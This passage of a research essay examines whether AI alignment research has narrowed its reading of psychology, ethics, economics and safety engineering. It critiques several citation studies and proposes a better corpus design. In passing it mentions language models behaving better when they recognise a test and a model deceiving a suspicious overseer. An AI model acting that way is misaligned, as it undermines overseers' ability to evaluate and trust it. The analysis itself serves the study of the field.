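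Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had decided to withhold most of its work for security reasons. They add that many interesting ideas appeared only in blogs and comments, which they thought made reinvention more likely. MIRI was known for work on logic and decision theory, so withholding its research would make the published field look narrower.

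Company laboratories also keep some reports internal. If these are mostly about engineering, published papers overstate how widely the laboratories read, and the error grows as the laboratories do more of the field's work. Companies already produce a good part of the public research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 corporate and 438 academic papers on safety and reliability from its sample of leading institutions between January 2020 and March 2025. Laboratories also publish research as blog posts, which a corpus of conference papers leaves out. *Safety blogs* found 59 posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic up to 2025, on safety and other subjects.

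Researchers also absorb ideas second-hand. A newcomer may learn from a forum post how economists think about delegating work to someone with different interests, and then cite only the post, or nothing. This probably happens more often as the field accumulates its own surveys and courses, so any decline in the use of outside ideas would look larger in reference lists than it is.

Researchers can cite works they haven't read or have only half read, so their references can hide a narrowing in their reading. Even a close look at a reference may not show how well its author knew the source. Jha and colleagues twice cite *Mind the Gap!* as a study of citation patterns, but it analysed co-authorship and explained that it avoided citations because they are a noisy signal of how researchers receive one another's work. Jha and colleagues may well have read it, but in a citation count their references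 to it would look the same as accurate ones.

AI tools have made it easier to cite papers without reading them. Silva and Oduro disclose that they used Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, and say they verified every citation. Less careful authors can add a paragraph of references to psychology or law in a few minutes. If many do, the references in recent papers will make their authors seem more widely read than they are.

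### A corpus that would suit the question

A larger corpus wouldn't remove these errors, because many of them change over time. A better design would reduce them:

- Cover every year since about 2014, and include conference and journal papers, preprints, Alignment Forum posts and laboratories' research posts. When one piece of work appears in several versions, count it once, at its earliest date, and use the fullest reference list.
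- Apply one written definition to all years. A language model can screen every title and abstract without a keyword filter, and two people should check a sample from each year. Ignore references, employers and motives when selecting papers.
- Label each item by sub-area and by which of Jha and colleagues' aims it serves, so that readers who prefer another boundary can recalculate the trend.
- Sample from each sub-area in each period, then weight the results by the sub-areas' real sizes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a protocol of this kind for a different question, with at least 30 papers from four sub-areas and two coders. All four are mainly empirical, so a study of outside reading would need to add theory.

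The corpus should include forum posts that make an argument or report a result, but not event notices or comments. Each paper or book that a post links to should count as one reference, however often the link appears. *A Tale of Two Communities* (2024) set a precedent by identifying the academic works cited on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sorting them by field. Links to other alignment posts, whether in a post or a paper, should count as references to the field's own literature. Coders should separately tally outside ideas that authors name without a source, in both posts and papers.

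The study should report posts and papers separately before combining them. It should also follow authors who published in both the early and late periods, to distinguish changes in reading habits from the effects of new people joining the field.

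## Whether references to other disciplines have declined

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of the disciplines that alignment papers cite. Juric and colleagues instead measured research activity, which rose significantly from 2015, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traced who writes with whom. Silva and Oduro come closest, showing how the mix of work at ten large conferences has changed. Papers that try to understand models, mostly through interpretability, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing models grew from 18% to 60%. However, the 2020 figures come from only 34 papers, and they don't examine whether the newer kind of paper cites other disciplines less.

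The same data suggest that safety research is far from the social sciences, but not that it is moving further away. About 1% of safety papers studied human participants, compared with roughly 10% of papers on AI ethics. The share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people was low but steady, at 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25. Evidence of a trend in the references themselves has to come from neighbouring fields.

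### Natural language processing

The best-documented decline is in natural language processing. Wahle and colleagues found that the share of the field's references going to disciplines other than computer science fell from about 46% in 1990 to 17% in 2020. According to the study's abstract, CFDI, an index of how evenly references are spread over fields, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value on record. By contrast, the average index for all 23 fields rose by 0.08 from 1980 to 2020, and the index for mathematics by 0.16.

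CFDI fell, but how far is less certain. The body of the paper reports a drop of 0.18 by 2020, or about 30%, which would leave the index near 0.4. The abstract's figure of 0.31 appears there as the end point of a different series, the diversity of the fields that cite language-processing papers, so the abstract may have mixed up the two. But a computer-science share of 83% would cap the pooled index at about 0.31, so the abstract's figure is plausible for 2022 even if it was taken from the wrong series. The share going to computer science is easier to interpret, and it clearly shows that the field turned inward.

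The remaining outside references also shifted between disciplines. Linguistics received 60.3% of references outside computer science in 2000 and 26.9% in 2020. The 2020 figure amounts to less than 5% of all references, even though the field studies language. Mathematics gained most of the share that linguistics lost, probably because deep learning relies on it, and psychology's share also grew. Counts of outside references don't distinguish between borrowing a tool, such as a theorem about optimization, and taking up another discipline's account of the problem.

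Citations within the field grew even faster. In 1980, 5% of references went to other language-processing papers, compared with 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. But in 2022 the field had only just reached the average for all 23 fields, so the rise is weaker evidence of insularity than it looks. Researchers in 1980 had very little language-processing literature to cite, and much of the rise came from the field building its own. Wahle and colleagues accept that growth may have driven some of these trends. They also suggest that authors now cite outside sources indirectly, through language-processing papers that cite them.

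Growth explains the dominance of computer science less well. The share of references that go to computer science is 73.9 percentage points above the average across fields in language-processing papers, but only 32.6 points above it in computer-science papers as a whole.

Among papers published before 2000, the most cited tended to have the most diverse reference lists, but this relationship was reversed for papers from 2010 to 2020. Wahle and colleagues find this alarming because newcomers learn from famous papers how a paper should look. The reversal could also have a less worrying cause, since the most-cited papers of the 2010s include many that introduce general-purpose methods, which people cite because they use them.

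Nobody appears to have extended the CFDI series past 2022. The nearest follow-up, *Citation Amnesia* (2024), studied the age of cited works and found that many fields began citing markedly newer work sometime between 2015 and 2019. The preference for recent papers was strongest in language processing and machine learning. Language-processing papers cite recent work from computer science and engineering but older work from mathematics and linguistics. If the preference for recent papers keeps growing, that older work is likely to be among the first to drop out of reference lists. The study leaves open whether the shift toward recent work is a normal part of a field's growth or a symptom of insularity.

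An update would also need a new set of papers. Wahle and colleagues drew theirs from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and authors have begun to leave its conferences. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, found that the share of new authors who publish mostly at ACL venues fell from 84% in 2019 to 74% in 2024, while the share who publish mostly at general machine-learning venues rose from 5% to 21%. Those who leave probably cite more machine learning than those who stay, so an update that covered only ACL papers would make the field look broader than it is.

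### Artificial intelligence as a whole

AI research has borrowed from other disciplines for longer than alignment research has, and its early years resemble alignment's. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracks citations from 1950 onwards using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In a summary of the same work, Frank and colleagues describe a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science".

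That list includes geography and art, which is a reason to be cautious about it. Few people worked on AI in the 1950s and 1960s, so a handful of papers or mistaken labels could greatly change the early figures. The decline in references to psychology is easier to believe, because many early researchers wanted to model human thought and most later ones don't.

Other fields have also lost contact with AI research. Frank and colleagues found that citations of AI papers by the social sciences and other fields haven't kept up with the growing output of those papers. Frank adds in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that companies have overtaken universities as the hubs of AI research, and that social scientists are less likely to cite work by companies. These findings concern who reads AI research but provide little evidence of what AI researchers read.

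Evidence on authors agrees with the evidence on references. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 AI papers posted between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a classifier to find sentences that express ethical or social concerns, including safety. The share of these sentences written by teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024, while the share from teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

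The drop to 3.8% somewhat overstates the decline in social scientists' participation, because teams that also include a natural scientist or a medical researcher fall into another category. Computer scientists who write about fairness or misinformation may also read the social science on those topics. Even so, 20.9% of the sentences from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars expressed such concerns, compared with 7.8% for teams of computer scientists alone. Background evidently affects what people write about, and it probably affects what they cite too.

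### Openness between subfields

One large study seems to contradict this. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web and information retrieval. According to its abstract, reliance on external disciplines has grown. Citations within general AI fell from 2.0 to 0.4 times the number expected by chance. The ratio also fell in most other subfields, but in computer vision it rose from 4.1 to 6.2.

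A falling ratio shows that subfields have become more open to each other, as one would expect after the same neural-network methods spread to all of them. Citations from computer vision to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 times the expected number, and those from language processing to machine learning rose from 0.6 to 1.1. This can happen without anyone reading outside computer science. If a language-processing paper with 40 references replaced ten from its own subfield with ten from machine learning, it would be more open to other subfields, but its share of references to outside disciplines would stay the same.

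The study also measured the diversity of disciplines directly, using Shannon entropy, which, like CFDI, is higher when references are spread more evenly over categories. References in machine learning scored about 1.9, and those in the other subfields about 1.5. These values changed little over the period, which does not support the abstract's claim of growing reliance on external disciplines.

Stable entropy doesn't refute Wahle and colleagues' finding of a decline either, because the categories are much finer. They include computer vision, information systems and computational mechanics as well as linguistics and experimental psychology. A paper that gives half its references to artificial intelligence, 30% to linguistics and 20% to psychology has the same entropy as one that gives half to artificial intelligence, 30% to computer vision and 20% to information systems, but only the first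 cites work outside computer science. The comparison also starts in 2000, after part of the decline that Wahle and colleagues measured, and includes 7,280 language-processing papers, compared with their 77,000.

*How Does Research Evolve?* suggests that the subfields are only modestly open to one another. In the 138,049 real citations it checked, language, machine-learning and vision researchers also preferred to cite their own communities. In 2022–2024, vision papers cited language-processing papers at only 0.11 times the random rate. Among citations between subfields, only those from vision to machine learning exceeded the random rate, at 1.12 times. The comparison of subfields found nearly the same figure, 1.1, for 2000–2024. The two studies disagree about the trend, perhaps because *How Does Research Evolve?* begins in 2015, when the subfields had already started to share methods.

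### Whether all of science is narrowing

A decline in one field would mean less if every science were narrowing, and researchers have disagreed for almost two decades about whether that is happening. In 2008 James Evans linked electronic publication to a narrowing of science and scholarship. A year later, Alan Porter and Ismael Rafols found that six research fields were becoming more interdisciplinary. But according to Wahle and colleagues' summary of that study, most of the growth was in links between neighbouring fields, and links between distant ones, such as materials science and clinical medicine, hardly increased.

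Scientists may well be citing nearby fields more and distant fields less. In that case, a measure that counts fields would rise, while one that gives more weight to distant fields could stay flat or fall. *The conservative turn in science* (2026), which covers 1960 to 2025, fits this pattern. It classifies citations by how the subfields of the citing and cited papers relate. The share it calls completely external fell from 50–60% to 20–30%, while the share in a mixed class, cross-external, rose from 20–40% to 50–60%. The share of citations completely within a subfield grew only from almost zero to 10%.

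Some of that shift may come from labelling. If a citation counts as completely external only when the two papers share no subfield, then giving papers more labels makes such citations rarer, even if reading habits stay the same. Wahle and colleagues found that papers in most fields have slightly more field labels now than in 1980.

The trend a study finds also depends on its starting year. *Evolving interdisciplinary contributions to global societal challenges* (2024) found that interdisciplinarity declined in many fields from about 1970 to 2000 and then rose in 10 of 19. A study starting in 1970 and one starting in 2000 could therefore report opposite trends from the same data. Tanmoy Chakraborty (2018) proposed a similar life cycle for the branches of computer science, in which a field first grows, then matures and only later becomes interdisciplinary. If alignment follows that course,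 narrow reading now would be a stage in its development. Language processing hadn't reached the interdisciplinary stage by 2022, after more than forty years.

In these studies, the average field's range of references to other disciplines, at least neighbouring ones, has held steady or broadened slightly since 1980. If alignment researchers now cite other disciplines less, these studies don't justify treating that as part of a universal trend, and the decline would need its own explanation.

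### How a change of mix looks like narrowing

A fall in the average CFDI could reflect a change in the mix of papers, even if nobody reads less widely. Suppose theoretical alignment papers have an average CFDI of 0.6 and empirical ones 0.3. If 60% of papers are theoretical, the field's average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. If the theoretical share drops to 10% and both groups cite exactly as before, the average is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33, almost a third lower.

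The change of mix can even hide a change in the opposite direction:

| What happens within the groups | Theory | Empirical | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Both read less widely | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Both read more widely | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

In the last row every group has broadened its reading, and the field's average is still 0.10 lower than at the start. To separate the two effects, let $w_g$ be the share of papers in group $g$ and $s_g$ the group's average score, with primes for the later period. The change in the overall average is then

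$$\Delta\bar{s} = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,s_g + \sum_g w'_g\,(s'_g - s_g)$$

The first sum is the effect of changes in the mix of groups, and the second is the effect of changes within groups. In the middle row of the table, the average falls by 0.20, with 0.15 due to the mix and 0.05 due to narrower reading within groups.

The decline that Wahle and colleagues report combines both effects. Natural language processing was a small field in the 1980s and later took in many people trained in machine learning. This change in who works in the field probably accounts for a good part of the decline, though how large a part is unknown.

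In alignment, the effect of the mix depends on which papers are counted. With the invented scores of 0.6 for theory and 0.3 for everything else, the shrinking share of agent foundations among Silva and Oduro's conference papers would lower the average only from 0.35 to 0.30, because these conferences never published much theory. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 dataset, which includes forum posts, the foundations cluster held about 31% of the articles, so the same scores give an average of 0.39. Using the forum for the early years and conferences for the later ones would therefore produce a decline of 0.09 through the choice of sources alone.

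Theoretical work hasn't declined everywhere, either. McKinlay and colleagues sorted papers on value alignment into proposals for how to think about the problem and methods for solving it. The balance between the two varied from year to year without a clear trend.

Even if the decline comes from a change in who works in the field, a newcomer who reads twenty recent papers will see fewer references to philosophy or economics than a newcomer did ten years ago. But urging researchers to read more widely would be the wrong response if those who used to read widely still do. It would make more sense to ask why so few new posts go to people like them.

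### How far the findings carry over to alignment

The case for applying these figures to alignment is that it shares institutions with the rest of machine learning. Silva and Oduro found 97.1% of safety papers at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where authors write for many of the same reviewers. More than a third of these papers are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, or about training models to behave well. Most of that work is on language models, so its reference lists are unlikely to differ much from those of other language-model papers. For a typical conference paper on alignment, a reasonable guess for the share of references to other disciplines is near the 17% that Wahle and colleagues found for 2020.

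The history of AI as a whole is probably a better parallel for the trend than that of language processing, since AI researchers also began by citing philosophy and moved towards mathematics and computer science. Language processing started from linguistics, whose data and methods engineers found they could do without. Alignment started from questions about what agents want and how they decide, which better hardware doesn't resolve. Some alignment researchers will therefore have reason to keep citing philosophy and decision theory while those questions remain open.

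Alignment also differs from natural language processing in pace. In language processing, the share of references to other disciplines fell by about one percentage point a year for thirty years. Alignment research is little more than a decade old, but its population has changed much faster. The mix of people in a field can change that quickly, but reading habits seldom do.

References to outside disciplines probably make up a smaller share of the average alignment paper's references than they did in the mid-2010s, and newcomers probably account for most of the difference. No study has compared researchers who do the same kind of work as before with their earlier counterparts, so it is unclear whether they now read less widely. The total number of outside references has almost certainly grown. The number of conference papers on safety grew about 38-fold in five years, so if reference lists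 stayed the same length, the total would have shrunk only if the outside share had fallen below a thirty-eighth of its earlier level. In language processing, the outside share fell to a little over a third of its earlier level over thirty years.

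## Which outside literatures are cited less than they could be

A smaller share of outside references is a loss only if the missing works would have helped. Whether a literature counts as underused depends on the baseline, which can be based on what other fields cite, which papers have similar texts, or what experts consider relevant. The same literature can be underused by one baseline but not by another.

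### Three baselines

Wahle and colleagues use relative citational prominence, which compares one field's citations with the average across fields. It is fairer to compare papers that do similar work. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) does this for papers from many disciplines, and finds that almost 75% of those that use AI methods cite at least one work of computer science, compared with under 30% of those that don't. Alignment papers in which people rate a model's answers could similarly be compared with papers on human-computer interaction that also collect ratings. If 60% of the interaction papers and 20% of the alignment papers cited research on questionnaire design, the gap would suggest that alignment researchers underuse it. But this assumes that people who study human-computer interaction cite about the right amount, and some of their references may be mere courtesies.

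Textual similarity can provide a baseline for how often one literature would be expected to cite another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to compare the texts of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and averaged the similarity between the two groups for each year. Measuring underuse would also require counting citations between similar papers. Suppose safety researchers cite 4% of the earlier safety papers that closely resemble their own, but only 1% of the ethics papers that resemble them just as closely. They would then be citing a quarter as many ethics papers as similarity predicts.

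This method misses literatures that describe the same problem in different words. Psychologists have long studied how people change their behaviour once they guess the purpose of an experiment, but their papers share little vocabulary with papers on language models that behave better when they recognise a test. The choice of model can also make the method circular. SPECTER, a popular model for comparing papers, was trained on citation networks, so it tends to place papers close together if researchers already cite them together and would be a poor guide to works that nobody has thought of citing.

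Experts can recognise a relevant idea under a different name, but they tend to recommend what they know. In *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in six subfields of psychology, including developmental and personality psychology, but not in comparative cognition, the study of how different species think. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend that subfield in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* because its methods suit subjects that aren't human. Experts also aren't the ones who have to spend weeks reading the literature they recommend.

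To show convincingly that a literature is underused, we would need both a count of citations and an independent judgement that the literature would help alignment researchers. The available studies usually have only one of these.

### Psychology

The best counts are for psychology. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, collected 25,843 papers from seven leading outlets in machine learning and language processing, nearly all from conferences in 2023 and 2024. They kept the 3,962 that mention language models in the title or abstract and looked up their references in Semantic Scholar. Of these papers, 1,006 (25%) cited at least one work that the database labels as psychology and not as computer science. Most of the original 25,843 papers are not about language models, although the study's introduction describes them all that way, which would make the share only 4%.

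The study covers language models in general and doesn't report results for alignment separately. It also has no baseline to compare the 25% with. A paper on running a model with less memory has no reason to cite psychology, while one on whether a model can manipulate its users probably does.

Even 25% probably overstates the interest in psychology, judging by the most cited works. Three of the top four are statistical tools: Fleiss's and Cohen's measures of how much raters agree beyond chance, and Spearman's correlation. The Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree with a statement, is also in the top ten. An engineer who asks three people to label some text and reports Fleiss's measure counts as citing psychology. Three other works in the top ten are classic studies of theory of mind, the ability to understand that others may have beliefs and intentions different from one's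 own.

Citing the tools doesn't mean using the theory behind them. Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

Psychologists use test theory to estimate how much of a difference between two test results is noise. Jiang and colleagues counted 145 citations to the theory but found that only a few papers model the error formally. This gap matters for safety benchmarks because, if one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and another refuses 88%, nobody can tell which is safer without an estimate of the error.

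The citation counts for theories are rough. A language model labelled each psychology work with the theories it involved, based on its title and abstract. A paper counted towards a theory if it cited any work with that label. Executive functions, the mental processes behind planning and self-control, received 197 citations, but some of those papers may have cited a work on planning without any interest in the theory.

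To find gaps, Jiang and colleagues asked experts to name theories that are well known in psychology but underexplored in research on language models. The experts named three for each of six areas:

| Area of psychology | Underexplored theories |
|---|---|
| Mental health | Biopsychosocial model (illness has biological, psychological and social causes); critical race theory (laws and institutions sustain racism); health belief model (people weigh risks, benefits and barriers before acting on their health) |
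| Education | Ecological systems theory (a child's development depends on family, school and culture); simple view of reading (comprehension requires decoding and understanding language); self-determination theory (people need autonomy, competence and connection) |
| Language | Predictive coding (the brain predicts its input and learns from errors); Hofstede's cultural dimensions (six ways in which national values differ); Grice's cooperative principle (speakers try to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative) |
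| Social cognition | Cognitive dissonance (people try to reduce conflict among their beliefs); elaboration likelihood model (people judge a message by its content or by surface cues); realistic conflict theory (competition for resources makes groups hostile) |
| Brain and cognition | Levels of processing (deeper processing produces longer-lasting memories); Piaget's stages of children's thinking; Hebbian theory (connections strengthen between neurons that fire together) |
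| Measurement and decisions | Lincoln and Guba's criteria for trustworthy qualitative research; prospect theory (losses weigh more than equal gains); framing theory (presentation changes interpretation) |

The study gives no citation counts for these eighteen, so readers can't check whether they are rarely cited. Two of them, the cooperative principle and Hebbian learning, look doubtful. Grice's theory of implied meaning, which grew out of the cooperative principle, is on the study's list of popular theories. Jiang and colleagues say that Hebbian learning directly influenced the design of neural networks. If so, the field absorbed the idea long ago and no longer needs to cite it.

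A theory can be relevant to language models without being relevant to alignment. Jiang and colleagues suggest that systems could apply the elaboration likelihood model by giving detailed arguments to attentive users and short emotional cues to inattentive ones. An alignment researcher would more likely treat this as a danger. The theory might help explain why people rating a model's answers prefer a confident tone to a correct answer when they are tired or don't know the subject. Prospect theory has a more direct use. Many systems learn from people's choices between two answers, and if raters penalize a flaw more than they reward an equal merit, the system will learn their loss aversion along with their judgement of quality.

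### How researchers use the psychology they cite

Jiang and colleagues also examined papers that cite research on theory of mind and describe four common kinds of misuse:

- **Overgeneralization.** Some papers treat different tests as equivalent. In the Sally-Anne task, a child has to realise that someone holds a false belief about where an object is. In the ice cream van task, the child has to work out what one person believes about another person's belief, which is harder.
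- **Partial citation.** Papers cite the famous studies of chimpanzees and autistic children but overlook less famous ones that fit their question better. One such study, by Wellman and Liu (2004), used a graded series of tasks to show that children acquire the ability in steps. It would suit research on how a model's abilities develop during training.
- **Misinterpretation.** Some papers cite work on brain regions to support claims about social behaviour. Others cite infants' eye movements as evidence of unspoken understanding, without mentioning that psychologists dispute this.
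- **Second-hand citation.** Researchers rely on other AI papers' summaries of psychology, so that one early misreading can spread through the literature.

These mistakes matter for safety. To keep deceiving a suspicious overseer, a model would have to reason about what the overseer thinks the model knows, which is closer to the ice cream van task. A high score pooled across both tests could hide whether the model can do this. But the study doesn't report how many papers contain each mistake.

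The mistakes also distort citation counts. Second-hand citation lowers them by hiding some of psychology's influence, while misinterpretation raises them by adding references that helped neither the reader nor the research.

Other evidence suggests that researchers use outside works more for support than for methods. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* includes a hand-labelled sample of 950 citations from papers that combine language processing with social science. These papers directly used the cited method or tool in 13% of citations to outside disciplines and 21% of citations within the field. They cited a work only to back up a claim in 24% of outside citations and 16% of those within the field. If alignment research is similar, citing more psychology would not by itself improve its experiments.

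### Whether interest in psychology is rising

Jiang and colleagues report that language-model papers increasingly cite psychology. These citations began to appear around March 2023, rose markedly from about July, and grew more slowly from mid-2024. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the first two changes were prompted by the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 2, a model that researchers could download and modify.

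The reported rise is in total citations, with no stated adjustment for the number of papers, and research on language models grew very fast in those years. Citations per paper could therefore have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

The dates are also a problem. The sample begins with the 2023 conferences, so the apparent start of the trend is close to the start of the data. If the study dates papers by when they first appeared online, the slowdown may be an artefact too, because the sample leaves out the 2025 conferences, where many papers from late 2024 were presented. Yearly counts of psychology citations per paper from about 2018 would show whether the trend and the slowdown are real.

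### Ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, is the most often cited evidence of a gap between safety and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller counted keywords from a safety list and an ethics list in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They classified authors whose papers matched only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and all others as mixed. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked co-authors.

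In this network, 83.1% of ties were within a group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The calculation probably included only ties within safety, within ethics or between the two, and excluded ties to mixed authors, because the three percentages then fit together exactly. For every 100 ties between the groups, 73.5% implies about 277 ties within safety and 68.2% implies about 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties are within groups, or 83.1%.

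In the network, 51.0% of authors were mixed, so the calculation must have either dropped them or assigned each to one side. If it dropped them, the 83.1% of ties found within a group leaves out the people most likely to connect the two fields. The remaining ties still show a real preference for partners in the same group, since about 51% would fall within a group if authors chose partners without regard to the label.

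The mixed label is unreliable because an author of safety papers receives it if even one ethics keyword appears in them. A single phrase could match both lists, since "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. It would be wrong to conclude either that half the authors do serious work in both fields or that the authors form two separate communities.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of them. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors. We can learn little about safety and ethics from this figure, because when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. In most networks,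 the shortest chains run through the people with the most contacts.

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety and an ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within that distance. By this measure, ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers, so part of the apparent divide reflects how scattered ethics research is.

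None of this measures reading, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring it. They collected 1,780 papers on safety, including preprints from laboratories, and 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. They used a language model to rate the full text of each paper on how much it engages with the other field, from never mentioning it to making it the central topic, and on how much it combines ideas from both fields. By these ratings, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Only 59 argued for connecting the two fields' problems in the way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend.

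The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but its ratings can't distinguish refusal from omission. A paper on the internal workings of a network may leave out ethics because it isn't relevant. The 95.4% figure also lacks a baseline. Most interpretability papers probably don't discuss the arguments of people who work on other safety problems either, and people wouldn't call that a schism. Some papers rated as disengaged may still cite the other field, because a passing citation earns a low engagement score.

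Whether ethics is underused probably depends on the kind of safety research. Silva and Oduro found that only 8.8% of safety papers used any of the vocabulary of ethics research. The share that mention harm to people ranges from 2% for interpretability to 46% for audits, with scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves) at 5% and red-teaming at 22%. People who do red-teaming and evaluation decide which outputs count as harmful, so they need to know who is harmed and how, which ethics researchers have studied for years. The case for underuse is therefore stronger in those areas than in interpretability. Counting the references in those papers would provide better evidence.

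### Theories of value

Alignment researchers often say they want systems to follow human values, which raises the question of what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) scored 94 papers on how they answer it, using questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. It found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use people's preferences in place of values, and 87% use some form of utility maximization. Only 9% treat principles as the basis of values, and 91% don't say whose values they mean.

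The choice of sample partly explains this. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers about training models on human feedback and gathered 576 later papers that cite them. They read the most cited of these and kept those that were really about value alignment. Training on human feedback usually means asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the system for producing the preferred kind. Papers that build on this method will naturally use preferences and maximize a score, and Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising. The results cover one large branch of alignment research but little of the philosophical work on forums or in journals.

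Some of the scores are also unreliable. Smart and colleagues report that annotators agreed about 85% of the time, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70%. One question asked whether a paper's account of values is "thin" (abstract and calculating) or "thick" (describing values as people live them in a particular society). The annotators agreed on only 53% of papers, little better than chance, so the finding that 66% are thin is very unreliable. They agreed about 85% of the time on preferences and utility, so those figures are more reliable.

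The study also says that alignment researchers have ignored anthropology, but it infers this from the assumptions in their papers and doesn't count references to anthropology or any other discipline. That is a reasonable way to find literatures that may be underused, since an author who had read much anthropology would probably not treat values as fixed and universal, as many of these papers do. But a few of the authors may know the literature well and have chosen a simpler model because they could train a system on it.

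The idea that people's choices reveal what they want comes from economics, and it now shapes most of these papers. Smart and colleagues point out that people inside and outside economics have long challenged it. Alignment researchers seem to have adopted the idea without the arguments about where it fails, so the neglected literature may be the criticism rather than economics as a whole. A count of citations to economics couldn't show this.

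Some alignment papers don't need a theory of value. A method for training on preferences more efficiently can be useful whatever values are. One paper in the sample says explicitly that researchers don't need to solve the philosophy of values before they can align a very capable model well enough to avoid catastrophe. This position is defensible if alignment means making systems do what their designers or users intend, but it is much weaker for a company that tells the public its product has human values.

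The study found a more practical gap, which is that only 29 of the 94 papers report how many people supplied the judgements. The study also states that 77% of the papers with human raters omit this number, but the two figures are inconsistent, because 29 papers would be the remaining 23% of 126 papers, not 94. Under either figure, many papers omit a number that any psychologist running a survey would be expected to report.

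### Safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have decades of experience in arguing that a system won't fail. Keivan Navaie, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares their standards with those of alignment research and reports a pilot study of ten papers. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. Navaie checked each for five practices:

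| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Is open about data and methods | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| States remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

The zero for independent verification is the most striking result. The interval, calculated by Wilson's method, shows how much a sample of this size can establish. When none of $n$ papers follows a practice, the upper limit is

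$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

with $z = 1.96$. For ten papers this gives 3.84/13.84, or 28%. If the full study, which is to cover at least 30 papers, also found none, the limit would fall to 11%. These limits allow for chance but not for errors of judgement, and Navaie was the only coder in the pilot.

The test is also very hard to pass. A paper scored only if it cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its own central claim, and such studies seldom exist when a new result is published. Ordinary papers in machine learning, and perhaps many in safety engineering, would also score near zero. A fairer comparison would look at what had happened to each claim two or three years after publication, and apply the same test to another field.

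The pilot measures what alignment researchers do rather than what they read. They might know the engineering literature but lack the time or money for independent checks. The four papers that reported worst-case results were all about red-teaming, safety evaluation or robustness, where the research aims to attack the system. This suggests that reporting worst-case results depends more on the task than on whether researchers know engineering.

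Part of the engineering literature doesn't transfer to alignment. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and engineers can work towards that figure because they know how components fail and how often. Navaie accepts that alignment has no comparable data and uses the figure only as an analogy. The most useful part seems to be the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have been adapting it to AI since at least 2024.

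### When neglect is reasonable

Researchers accused of ignoring a literature are sometimes right that it doesn't help them. Voudouris and colleagues argue that tests designed for people can make an AI system look more or less capable than it is, so an evaluator who ignored those tests would avoid some mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues still conclude that evaluators should borrow from another literature, research on animals.

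Another possibility is that researchers get the ideas second-hand. Markus and colleagues suggest that computational social science, which studies society with large datasets and algorithms, may help explain why research on AI and society involves fewer social scientists. Computer scientists can learn some sociology from that hybrid field, but the mistakes with theory of mind show that second-hand ideas aren't always accurate.

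But low citation counts can't show that a literature is useless, because researchers who have never tried it produce the same counts as researchers who tried it and gave up. Other evidence could tell the two apart:

| Evidence | If the literature doesn't help | If researchers overlook it |
|---|---|---|
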